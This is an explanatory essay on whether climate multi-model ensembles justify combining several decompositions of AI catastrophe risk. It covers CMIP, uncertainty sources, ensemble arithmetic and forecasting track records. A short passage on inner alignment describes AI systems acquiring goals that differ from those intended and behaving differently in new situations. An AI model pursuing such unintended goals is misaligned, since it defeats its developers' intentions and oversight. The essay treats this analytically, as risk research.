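# Multi-model ensembles in climate science and forecasting as a precedent for using several decompositions of AI risk

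## What are multi-model ensembles, and why compare them with AI risk judgments?

A multi-model ensemble is a set of differently built models of the same system that are given the same task and whose results are considered together. Climate scientists use these ensembles to project warming. *Climate model projections from the Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) of CMIP6* (Tebaldi, Debeire and colleagues, 2021) compares results from research groups around the world that fed the same future greenhouse gas concentrations into their own models. Each main scenario was run on 33 to 39 models. Under SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario, the models projected that the last two decades of this century would be 1.27 to 3.00°C warmer than 1995–2014. That range covers the central 90% of a bell curve fitted to the models' results. Because every model received the same concentrations, most of the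 spread comes from the models themselves. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the next generation of models had not yet produced its first results as of September 2026.

Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are much further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10–20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The median answer in a February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was also 25%, though a commenter pointed out that such a group tends to include people who are already highly concerned.

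Nobody gave these people a common task. Hinton estimated the chance of human extinction, Amodei the chance of things going "really, really badly", and the survey respondents the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. People also break the question up differently. Someone who pictures a chain of failures that must all happen before disaster strikes tends to reach a lower number than someone who pictures a list of safeguards that must all hold, even when both know the same facts.

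*A model based approach to AI existential risk* points out that one AI expert often puts the risk at 15% where another puts it at 80%. Two meteorologists rarely differ that much about tomorrow's rain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that the insiders' term "p(doom)" is shorthand for a best guess. Climate scientists have spent decades working out what to do with models that disagree, which raises the question of whether people who judge AI risk should copy them.

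### What can be wrong with a model

A model is a simplified version of a system, explicit enough to calculate with. It consists of the quantities its builders chose to track and rules for how those quantities affect one another. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and computes, step by step, how air, water and heat move between the cells. Clouds and turbulence are mostly too small for the grid to capture, so modellers estimate their effects with approximate formulas based on what the grid does capture.

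*The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) distinguishes several sources of error. One is the starting conditions. Two runs of the same model that begin with slightly different weather will soon have storms on different days. This matters a great deal for next week's forecast but very little for a thirty-year average. A partial exception is that in some models the Atlantic's circulation varies slowly over decades, so the ocean's starting state can affect projections for a long time.

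Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, such as the number that governs how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Researchers explore this uncertainty by running one model many times with different values. Hausfather used 841 calibrated versions of one simple climate model to get an early estimate of warming under the new scenarios. For the medium scenario, they gave 2.2 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, relative to 1850–1900.

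Structural uncertainty is doubt about how to build the model. For example, one version of the climate model EC-Earth includes vegetation that responds to the changing climate, and another does not. Adjusting the parameters of the version without it will not add that vegetation. Tebaldi and Knutti make the general point that varying the parameters of a single model, however widely, can hardly capture structural uncertainty. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, follow the philosopher Wendy Parker in treating structural uncertainty as doubt about what structure would be adequate. Nobody is looking for a perfect structure, since every climate model leaves things out.

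(What people will emit is a further unknown. Climate scientists handle it by running separate scenarios, and the designers of the latest set attach no probabilities to them.)

Different ensembles measure different kinds of uncertainty. *Box 4.1 Figure 1* from the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate research, compares 50 runs of a single Canadian model with projections from the whole collection of models. The 50 runs show how much chance alone can change the result, but not whether the Canadian team built its model well. To assess that, researchers need models from other teams that made different choices. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count over 84 models from at least 43 institutions in CMIP, the international project in which climate models run identical experiments.

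Researchers can compare models without merging them, by looking at the spread of results or at an outlier. A combined forecast turns several forecasts into one. Tebaldi and Knutti describe an early climate example that weighted 17 models equally. The probability that warming would exceed 1°C by the time carbon dioxide doubled was the share of models in which it did. If 14 of the 17 had exceeded 1°C, the forecast would have been 82%. The average of ten economists' guesses about next year's inflation is also a combined forecast, even if none of them uses a model.

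### Two ways of breaking up the AI problem

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what they are meant to pursue. Writers often break this problem into parts, but they do so for two different purposes, and only one produces results that could be averaged.

A risk decomposition splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into steps or routes that someone can estimate separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires that somebody builds a dangerously capable system (80%), the system has the wrong goals (25%), and people fail to stop it (50%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. This breakdown is conjunctive, meaning that every step has to occur. In a disjunctive breakdown, any one route is enough. If there are three independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance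 of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 27%.

The parallel with climate models is fairly close. The choice of steps and routes corresponds to a model's structure, and the probabilities people enter at each step correspond to its parameters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step conjunctive breakdown has produced disagreement about both. Outside reviewers disagreed about the parameters when they put their own numbers on the steps, and *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports that their totals varied dramatically. A few reviewers disagreed about the structure and were reluctant to accept the six steps at all. So differences in how people break up the question explain only part of the spread in AI risk estimates.

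A model's structure does affect its estimate, though. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which several layers protect humanity from destruction. He argues that the probability of doom depends on how the layers relate to one another, and that it is higher than it first appears for someone with no reason to favour any outcome over another.

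A problem decomposition divides the alignment problem into subproblems. The best-known example separates outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment means specifying the right objective. A video site fails at this if it wants satisfied viewers but trains its recommendation system to maximise clicks. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the specified objective. The usual analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans ended up wanting things like status, pleasure and art, and many use birth control. The worry is that AI training works in a similar way. It selects for good performance during training, and quite different goals can produce equally good performance there but lead to different behaviour in new situations.

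This gives a researcher two subproblems to work on but no probabilities. To estimate the probability of disaster, someone would have to build a risk decomposition by judging how likely each subproblem is to remain unsolved, whether failing to solve one of them is enough for disaster, whether the system would be powerful enough to do lasting damage, and whether anyone would stop it in time.

### The argument from precedent

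At least one project has tried to treat rival accounts of AI risk as an ensemble. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* comes from that project, Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), which set out to evaluate several conflicting models of AI catastrophe and treat them as competing "experts". The interactive model that the team published in 2023 only partly does this. It contains one detailed decomposition, Carlsmith's, which users can compare with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe or of transformative technology came true.

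Spelled out, the argument for going the whole way runs like this:

1. Combining structurally different models of a system improves judgment about that system, compared with relying on one model.
2. It does so under certain conditions. The models have to address the same question, each has to carry some information about the answer, and their errors have to be at least partly independent.
3. The available decompositions of AI risk meet those conditions.
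4. So people who judge AI risk should combine several decompositions.

Premise 1 contains the precedent. Tebaldi and Knutti cite forecasts of malaria, crop yields and El Niño in which several models together did better than one. They add that an equally weighted average of climate models usually matches observations more closely than any single model does. The advantage is greatest across many measures at once, and the best single model may do about as well on any one measure. The other support for this premise is research on human forecasters, which also compares combined predictions with individual ones.

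Premise 2 is needed because averaging works by cancelling errors. If one model runs a degree too warm and another a degree too cool, their average is right, but if both run a degree too warm, so does the average, and adding a third model with the same fault doesn't help. Climate scientists have long acknowledged this. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that the average should outperform individual models to the extent that their errors are independent, but that the models share systematic errors.

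Only premise 3 is specific to AI, and success with climate models cannot establish it. The MTAIR team, which is sympathetic to the approach, raises two difficulties for this premise. The first is that arguments about AI risk often rest on concepts that do not fit together, so it is hard to be sure that two decompositions address the same question. The second is that counting the arguments on each side does not work, because their underlying assumptions nearly always overlap a good deal, and two decompositions that look quite different can therefore be wrong for the same reason.

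### What "combine" could mean

Even someone who grants all the premises has to decide what the conclusion recommends, because "combine" covers at least three practices.

The most literal approach is to average the numbers. If one decomposition puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% and another puts it at 30%, the simple average is 17%, and a person following that rule reports 17% whatever they privately think of the two arguments. This is a form of pooling, which means combining several probabilities for the same event into one by a stated rule. The rule can include weights. In the MTAIR model, a user can make Carlsmith's decomposition count three times as much as the broader considerations, while participants in a later workshop on the model recommended counting the two equally. Pooling requires every contributor to give a probability for the same event. Averaging Hinton's figure for extinction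 with Amodei's for things going very badly would not give the probability of any particular event.

A person could also weigh the breakdowns in their head. They might read both, decide that the 4% one leaves out a plausible route to disaster and that the 30% one includes the same danger twice, and settle on 12% without a formula. The quality of that estimate depends on how well the person uses several lines of reasoning at once. The relevant evidence comes from studies of people, such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's comparison of experts who draw on many frameworks with experts who reason from one big theory, rather than from findings that averages beat single models.

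Researchers can also use several breakdowns without merging them. A research group might use one to decide which safeguards to build and another to look for dangers that the first leaves out, without working out what the two imply together. Climate scientists also use ensembles this way. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a case in which one set of El Niño predictions stood out from the rest of an ensemble, and researchers traced the difference to a previously unknown fault in the underlying data. Averaging the predictions would have obscured that difference. Katzenberger and colleagues also warn that averaging can smooth away extremes, or a real signal that only a few of the models capture. The division between outer and inner alignment has no probability to average, but it can still be useful in this way, because a team that has only worried about specifying the right objective may not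 think to check whether the system adopted it.

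## How does climate science compare different models?

Early comparisons of climate models were rather haphazard. Computers were too slow for many long simulations, and Katzenberger and colleagues note that the field lacked a clear experimental strategy. The first systematic international comparison, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), began in 1990. In a model intercomparison, many groups run their own models through identical experiments and publish the output in one format. AMIP covered only the atmosphere. Every group fed its model the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so any difference in rainfall between two models had to come from how they simulated the atmosphere.

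The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed later in the 1990s. "Coupled" means the models also simulate the ocean, and the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. The first phase consisted only of control runs, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant so that researchers can see how a model's climate behaves on its own. Later phases added simulations of the past and of possible futures. By 2001, the IPCC was presenting many of its results as averages across models.

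CMIP eventually grew so large that it became a burden. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, endorsed 22 intercomparison projects, and modelling centres hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC report that followed. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out a lighter design. Each group has to run a small core of experiments. An optional set, the Assessment Fast Track, supplies the simulations that the next IPCC report needs most. Other work, including the 42 community projects registered with CMIP, follows its own timetable.

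Katzenberger and colleagues' count of 84 or more models covers the whole archive. For CMIP7 alone, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. They hoped to see the first datasets by the summer of 2026, but in September groups were just starting their simulations. Some results were available by mid-November. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), from a European ocean modelling project, advertises a seminar on results from data that groups had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international research programme on the ocean and climate, plans a workshop in January 2027 on the simulations available by then, and gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for the IPCC report. So most of what researchers know about how these ensembles behave still comes from CMIP6 and earlier phases.

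### What happens in one round

Researchers first have to agree on what to simulate. CMIP7's core experiments include one that holds greenhouse gases at their 1850 level for centuries, one that recreates the climate from 1850 to 2021, and one that suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide. Nobody expects a sudden quadrupling, but such a large change makes a model's response easy to see. Researchers use this experiment to estimate climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Dunne and colleagues now recommend simulating 300 years instead of 150 to get a more reliable estimate.

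Agreeing on scenarios for the future takes longer. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe a process that began with a meeting in June 2023 and produced seven scenarios after several rounds of review, one of them with an advisory group of around 80 people. In the highest scenario, governments roll back their climate policies, and in the lowest, warming ends the century close to 1.5°C. Hausfather puts warming in 2100 at between 1.6 and 3.3°C across the new set, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C across the old one. The upper end fell because Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions trends have made the old highest scenario implausible. They admit that plausibility is a subjective judgment. The warming figures are also central estimates, and IAMC's *Scenarios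 for CMIP7*, from a consortium of emissions modellers, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

Every group then gets the same input data on greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanic eruptions, sunlight and land use. Otherwise, a group with an outdated record of volcanic eruptions would get different temperatures for reasons unrelated to its model.

Giving every model the same inputs can hide disagreement between them, though. In earlier rounds, the organisers told the models how much carbon dioxide would be in the air in each future year. In reality that depends partly on how much of our emissions plants and oceans absorb, which is uncertain. Most CMIP7 scenarios will instead give the models emissions and have them calculate the concentration. When some CMIP6 models did this for the past, their carbon dioxide levels for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.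 Van Vuuren and colleagues expect that the change may widen the range of results. The old range was narrower partly because the organisers had fixed something that the models would have disagreed about, so a wider range wouldn't mean that scientists had become less sure about the climate. Similarly, if a group of AI risk forecasters all agreed to assume that governments will regulate AI strictly, their estimates might move closer together even though they had learned nothing new.

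Each group then prepares and runs its own model. Modellers first tune it by adjusting uncertain parameters, such as those for clouds, until the results look more like observations. They also let the model run until its climate stops drifting, a process called spin-up. In December 2025, ACCESS-NRI's *Australia's climate future* described the country's new model as in the final stage of this process. CMIP doesn't prescribe how to do it, so groups differ here too. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage each group to run every scenario at least five times from different starting conditions, to show how much of the result is due to chance.

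Finally, the groups publish their output in a public archive. They must first register their model and its grid, and CMIP's guidance gives every run a four-part label that identifies the individual run, the method of starting it, the version of the physics and the inputs. Someone without a supercomputer can therefore compare the monsoons in forty models without requesting data from each group. In CMIP7, software also compares each model with observations as soon as its data appear, so that its developers quickly see where it goes wrong.

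### Where the models differ

All the models start from the same physics: the equations of motion for air and water, and the laws governing heat and radiation. No computer can solve these equations exactly for the whole planet, so modellers have to make choices. Some divide the globe along lines of latitude and longitude, others project a cube onto a sphere, and others build their grid from an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. They also use different numerical methods to step the equations forward in time. The largest doubts concern the approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence, which differ from group to group. (Some groups also share code, so the models are less varied than a list of their names suggests.)

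Because the experiments are identical, researchers can often trace a disagreement to one of these choices. Katzenberger and colleagues describe studies of tropical cyclones, which are much stronger in some models than in others. A significant part of the spread came from how the models handle convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Differences in the large-scale climate around the storms did not fully explain the spread. Another study found that the storms' wind structure depends strongly on how fine the model's grid is.

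When a comparison of models leaves several possible causes, researchers can simulate a simpler planet. In one experiment, Katzenberger and colleagues replaced the continents with a single strip of land circling a planet otherwise covered in water. They moved the strip north and south and changed how much sunlight it reflected to see how each change affected the monsoon.

Comparing models with observations can also show when one gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. In CMIP6 models, errors in the amount of cloud partly cancelled errors in the amount of water the clouds held, so the clouds' overall effect on sunlight and heat looked more accurate than either amount did. Adding a real process to a model doesn't guarantee a better result. Only one CMIP6 model explicitly represented the microbes that break down carbon in soil, and Dunne and colleagues report that its simulation of soil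 carbon was among the least accurate.

Outliers can also be useful, as when El Niño predictions exposed faulty data, so researchers have to find out why a model differs before discarding it.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the models?

A range of projections for 2050 combines uncertainty about emissions, natural variability and the models. Climate scientists often separate these with a method that Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton published in 2009. They fit a smooth curve to each model's temperature over time and treat the deviations from it as natural variability. They measure model uncertainty by the differences between models' curves under the same emissions scenario, and emissions uncertainty by the differences between the scenarios' multi-model averages.

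Here is an example with invented numbers. Under low emissions, model A gives 1.0°C of warming by 2050 and model B gives 1.8°C. Under high emissions, they give 1.4 and 2.2°C. Within each scenario, both models are 0.4°C from their average. The averages for the two scenarios are 1.4 and 1.8°C, each 0.2°C from the overall mean. Suppose natural wiggles typically add or subtract 0.1°C. Squaring each of these distances gives its variance, and variances from separate sources can be added:

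total = model + scenario + natural = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21

So the models account for about 76% of the variance, the scenarios for 19% and natural variability for 5%. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), citing Hawkins and Sutton, reports that models also contribute the largest share around 2050 for many real variables and regions.

The weak point of this method is the smooth curve, which will follow any natural ocean swing that lasts for decades. The method then counts part of the swing as the model's response to greenhouse gases, so two identical models whose swings happened at different times would seem to disagree. To avoid this, researchers have to run each model they want to compare many times, with slightly different starting conditions. The swings come at different times in different runs and largely cancel out in the average, which leaves the model's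 response to its inputs. The spread of the runs around that average is natural variability.

The percentages of uncertainty attributed to scenarios and models also depend on what the organisers decided to include. A narrower set of scenarios, like the one for CMIP7, reduces the scenario share even if nobody has learned anything new about the climate. Letting the models calculate carbon dioxide concentrations themselves increases the model share.

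A similar split would be useful for AI risk. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 40% may have different views about how AI systems behave, or they may be imagining different policies. Asking both for estimates under the same few policy scenarios would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the range is not a probability range

Suppose that 36 out of 40 climate models project more than 2°C of warming under some scenario. The 40 models are an ensemble of opportunity, a set made up of whatever models happen to exist, so this result doesn't establish a 90% chance of exceeding 2°C. That estimate would be reasonable if the models were a fair sample of all the defensible ways to build a climate model, and if the real climate were likely to behave like another member of that sample.

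The set of available models depends on which groups have the money, staff and computers to build and run them. Some contributors are large centres with decades of experience, and others are newer groups running adapted versions of existing models. Some centres submit the same model twice, with a fine grid and a coarse one. If a centre whose model warms more than most submitted five more versions of it, the share of models above 2°C would rise to 41 out of 45, or 91%, although the extra versions would add little new evidence about the climate.

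The real climate can also fall outside the models' range. Dunne and colleagues give the example of the tropical Pacific, where in recent decades the west has warmed strongly while the east has cooled slightly, the opposite of what the models show on average. Observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean are at the edge of the range of CMIP6 simulations or beyond it. The models may be getting the response to greenhouse gases wrong, producing too little natural variability, or both. Either way, someone who had treated the models' range as a 90% probability range would have been too confident.

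The range can also be too wide, for instance if it includes models that reproduce the past poorly. So the range that Tebaldi and colleagues reported for the middle scenario is the spread of results from a particular set of models. Turning it into a probability requires an argument about how those models relate to the real climate.

### How well did past projections do?

Climate modellers have been publishing projections since the early 1970s, which is long enough to check some of them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with observations from the year it was published to 2017, or to the year the projection ended if that was earlier. A projection passed if the known uncertainties could explain the gap between it and the observations.

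Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

But a good model can still produce a wrong projection. If the modeller overestimates how quickly emissions will grow, for example, the model will project too much warming even if its physics is right. So Hausfather and colleagues ran a second test using forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. They divided the warming by the change in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, roughly the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If temperature rose 0.6°C while forcing rose 1.2 watts per square metre, for example, this gives 1.85°C per doubling. They did this for both the projections and the real world, then compared the results.

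Fourteen of the 17 passed this test. The best-known example is the middle scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because they expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases that include CFCs). The warming it projected relative to forcing was consistent with observations.

The improvement is a little less impressive than it looks. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which makes it harder to rule a projection out. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. One projection from 1970 passed the first test but failed the second. Like several others from that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to greenhouse gases, when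 the ocean actually slows the warming by absorbing heat. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide. Its temperatures came out about right because the assumption made it too warm and the omission made it too cool.

Still, this is a good record, especially for the 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling. However, it covers only global average temperature, and regional rainfall is much harder to project. It also contains almost no evidence about ensembles, because the IPCC did not use an average of many models as its main projection until 2007. Hausfather and colleagues left that projection out of their main count because ten years of observations were too few to judge it.

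Newer ensembles are only now becoming old enough to check against later observations. CMIP6's simulations of the past end in 2014, so its developers could not have tuned their models to the decade of rapid warming that followed. Watson-Parris and colleagues have built a set of tests that use observations since 2015. They warn that natural variability can dominate over a single decade, so a model could match this one well and still be wrong about 2050.

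## Why does a combined forecast often beat its parts?

Averaging helps because of a piece of arithmetic that holds for any set of numerical forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) applied it to groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and the social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

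The spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. It measures how much the forecasts differ, and anyone can calculate it before the truth is known.

Suppose three models forecast 2.0, 2.8 and 4.5, and the true value is 3.0. The average forecast is 3.1, so its squared error is 0.01. The individual forecasts missed by 1.0, 0.2 and 1.5, and the squares of those misses average about 1.097. The forecasts lie 1.1, 0.3 and 1.4 away from their average, and the squares of those distances average about 1.087. Subtracting 1.087 from 1.097 gives 0.01, which equals the squared error of the average forecast, in line with the identity.

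The proof takes a few lines. Call one member's forecast f, the average of all the forecasts m, and the truth t. A member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

f − t = (f − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − t)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

When we average this over all the members, the middle term vanishes, because m − t is the same for every member and the differences f − m add up to zero (m is the average forecast). That leaves the members' average squared error on the left, and the spread plus the squared error of the average forecast on the right. Moving the spread to the left gives the identity.

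Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. This holds for any set of forecasts, even if they are biased, unreasonable or not independent.

### Where the guarantee stops

Now add 2.0 to each of the three forecasts, so that they become 4.0, 4.8 and 6.5. The models disagree exactly as much as before, and the spread is still 1.087. But their average is now 5.1, and its squared error is 4.41. Averaging has removed just as much error as it did the first time. The trouble is that the models now have a large shared error, which averaging cannot touch. Nobody looking only at the forecasts could tell the good set from the bad one. (How much models' errors overlap in practice, and how many independent models a set is really worth, is a separate question.)

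The shifted example also shows that the average can be less accurate than the best member. The model that forecast 4.0 has a squared error of only 1.00. The average beat all three models in the original example only by luck. If the truth had been 2.8 instead of 3.0, the middle model would have been exactly right and the average would have been off by 0.3.

The squared error of an average forecast is never greater than the average squared error of its members. People often describe this as a guarantee that the average does at least as well as the typical member, but the average can still do worse than most of them. Suppose ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. Nine answer 0 and one answers 10. Their average is 1, which has a squared error of 1, while the members' average squared error is 10. Nine of the ten people are still more accurate than the average.

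Disagreement alone doesn't improve the average. If a fourth model that forecasts 9.0 joins the original three, the spread rises from 1.09 to 7.34, but the average moves to about 4.6 and its squared error rises from 0.01 to 2.48, because the new model added more error than disagreement. A person who wants a better average should therefore look for forecasts that are both different and reasonably good.

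The average often beats the best member, mostly because the best member on one occasion is not the best on the next. Suppose one forecaster is 2 degrees too warm on Monday and exactly right on Tuesday, and another is exactly right on Monday and 2 degrees too warm on Tuesday. Each has an average squared error of 2 over the two days. The average of their forecasts is 1 degree too warm on both days, so its average squared error is 1. It is less accurate than one of the forecasters each day but more accurate than either overall, even though their errors were never in opposite directions.

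If two forecasters are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the mean squared error of their average is a quarter of the sum of their individual mean squared errors. The average therefore beats the better forecaster as long as the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. For example, if their mean squared errors are 1 and 2, the average's is 0.75. If they are 1 and 5, the average's is 1.5, and anyone who knows which forecaster is better would do better to ignore the other or give it much less weight. When the two tend to make the same mistakes, they have to be closer in quality for averaging to help.

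### Does this work for probabilities?

The same identity holds for probability forecasts under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 5%, 20% and 50%. Their average is 25% and the variance is 0.035. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.5975, while the 25% forecast scores 0.5625. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.0975 and 0.0625. Either way, the 25% forecast beats the average score by 0.035, which is the variance. This guarantee matters for a question like AI catastrophe because it holds for a single event, whatever the outcome.

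This guarantee is modest because it only compares the score of 25% with the average score of the three people who gave the estimates. It doesn't establish that 25% is a reasonable probability. If all three overlooked the same route to disaster, averaging their estimates won't correct the omission. The guarantee also covers only the plain average, and other rules for pooling probabilities sometimes do better.

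### Sales, passengers and epidemics

Only a track record can show whether an average beats its best member or comes close to it. The classic early test is *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two standard statistical methods for predicting airline passenger traffic. Over one year of monthly forecasts, the errors of the two methods had variances of 196 and 188. Averaging the forecasts with equal weights reduced the variance to 150, about 20% below that of the better method. The sample was tiny, but the result surprised people because it had seemed natural to discard the worse method.

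The M4 competition tested the idea on a far larger scale. Its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), gave entrants 100,000 series of past data, such as sales and economic statistics, and scored how well they predicted the next values. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. None of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three simple methods.

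But the winner was a single hybrid design rather than a mixture of many independent methods. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, joined a neural network to a traditional statistical formula, and the result was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark. Smyl also averaged the output of several versions of the design, so averaging still contributed.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups, which all had to forecast the same quantities in the same format and give ranges as well as single numbers. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared the hub's combined forecast of deaths with 27 individual models from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Only about two thirds of the individual models did better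 than a naive baseline, and their accuracy varied a lot between places and periods, so the best model could not easily have been chosen in advance. For most of this time the hub used the median of the submitted forecasts, which a few extreme forecasts can't shift very far.

Forecasts of cases were much less reliable. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined about 9.7 million predictions from 24 teams. Combined forecasts again did better than the alternatives, but they could still be poor. When cases were rising quickly, as in the Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Many of the models were wrong at once, in the weeks when hospitals most needed a warning.

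### Climate models and seasonal forecasts

Climate scientists have tested multi-model averages mainly against the climate of the recent past. Katzenberger and colleagues list a series of studies in which the average did better than individual models. Two of the best known appeared in 2008. In *Performance metrics for climate models*, Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux compared 22 models with observations of many variables, and the average outperformed the individual models in nearly every respect. In *How Well Do Coupled Models Simulate Today's Climate?*, Reichler and Kim combined the errors on more than a dozen variables into one index and applied it to three generations of models. The average again outperformed the individual models.

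This is like the Monday and Tuesday example, but with places and variables instead of days. One model is too wet over the Amazon, another is too cold over Siberia, and no model is the best everywhere, so the average of the models has the best total score. That result is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because modellers had already seen the observations used for scoring when they tuned their models.

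Seasonal forecasts provide a harder test, because forecasters start their models from current conditions and find out a few months later whether they were right. Katzenberger and colleagues report that a North American system combining several models was more accurate than the individual models forecasters had used before, and that its probabilities better matched what happened. They also note that the forecasts continue when one modelling centre has to drop out for technical or political reasons.

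A combination can beat its best member even though it also contains the bad ones, which is rather puzzling. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) tried to explain this in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* They wrote a program that generated artificial forecasts, which let them set how skilful and how overconfident each model was. A model is overconfident if its runs cluster too tightly. For example, all of them might predict a summer between 1.0 and 1.4 degrees warmer than usual when the model's accuracy justifies a range of 0 to 2.5.

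In these experiments, a combination could beat the best model only if the individual models were overconfident, meaning that their forecast ranges were too narrow. Mixing in a second model's runs widened the range and moved its centre closer to the truth on average. Overconfidence greatly worsens a probability forecast's score, so the wider range did better. Adding even a clearly worse model could improve the mixture. Weigel and colleagues then found the same pattern in real seasonal temperature forecasts.

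People who estimate AI risk seem likely to be overconfident too. When one well-informed person puts the probability of a certain kind of catastrophe at 99% and another puts it at almost zero, at least one of them is probably much too sure. This is a reason to expect some benefit from combining their estimates, though combining them would not remove errors they share.

### Hurricane tracks

The best long-running comparison between single models and averages comes from hurricanes. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position and scores the models on the same cases.

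Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the centre also calculates skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved. In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's average error at two days was 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 53.4, a skill of 72%.

Forecasters use several "consensus aids", which combine the models. One is a plain average of predicted positions. Another, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights models by their past performance and tries to correct their known biases. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that consensus aids were the best guidance for Atlantic storm tracks over the 2023 to 2025 seasons. The best single model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather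 Forecasts, had about 5% less skill than the consensus aids at most lead times. This small advantage over the best individual model is consistent with the studies of climate models and epidemics.

In 2025 the pattern broke. The centre started using an AI system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that system beat the consensus aids on Atlantic tracks at every lead time up to four days. These are the average errors in nautical miles that Cangialosi and colleagues report:

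| Atlantic track forecast, 2025 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American global model, single run | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| American global model, average of many runs | 40.1 | 68.4 | 100.4 | 146.4 | 192.3 |
| European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Plain consensus | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
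| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |

At three days, DeepMind's error was 24% smaller than that of the corrected consensus. The European model's skill was 65%, the corrected consensus's 70% and DeepMind's 77%, so DeepMind improved on the corrected consensus by more than the consensus improved on the European model. At five days, the corrected consensus did better than DeepMind. The plain consensus did worse than the European model at four and five days, so an average can do worse than a good single model even when that model doesn't use AI.

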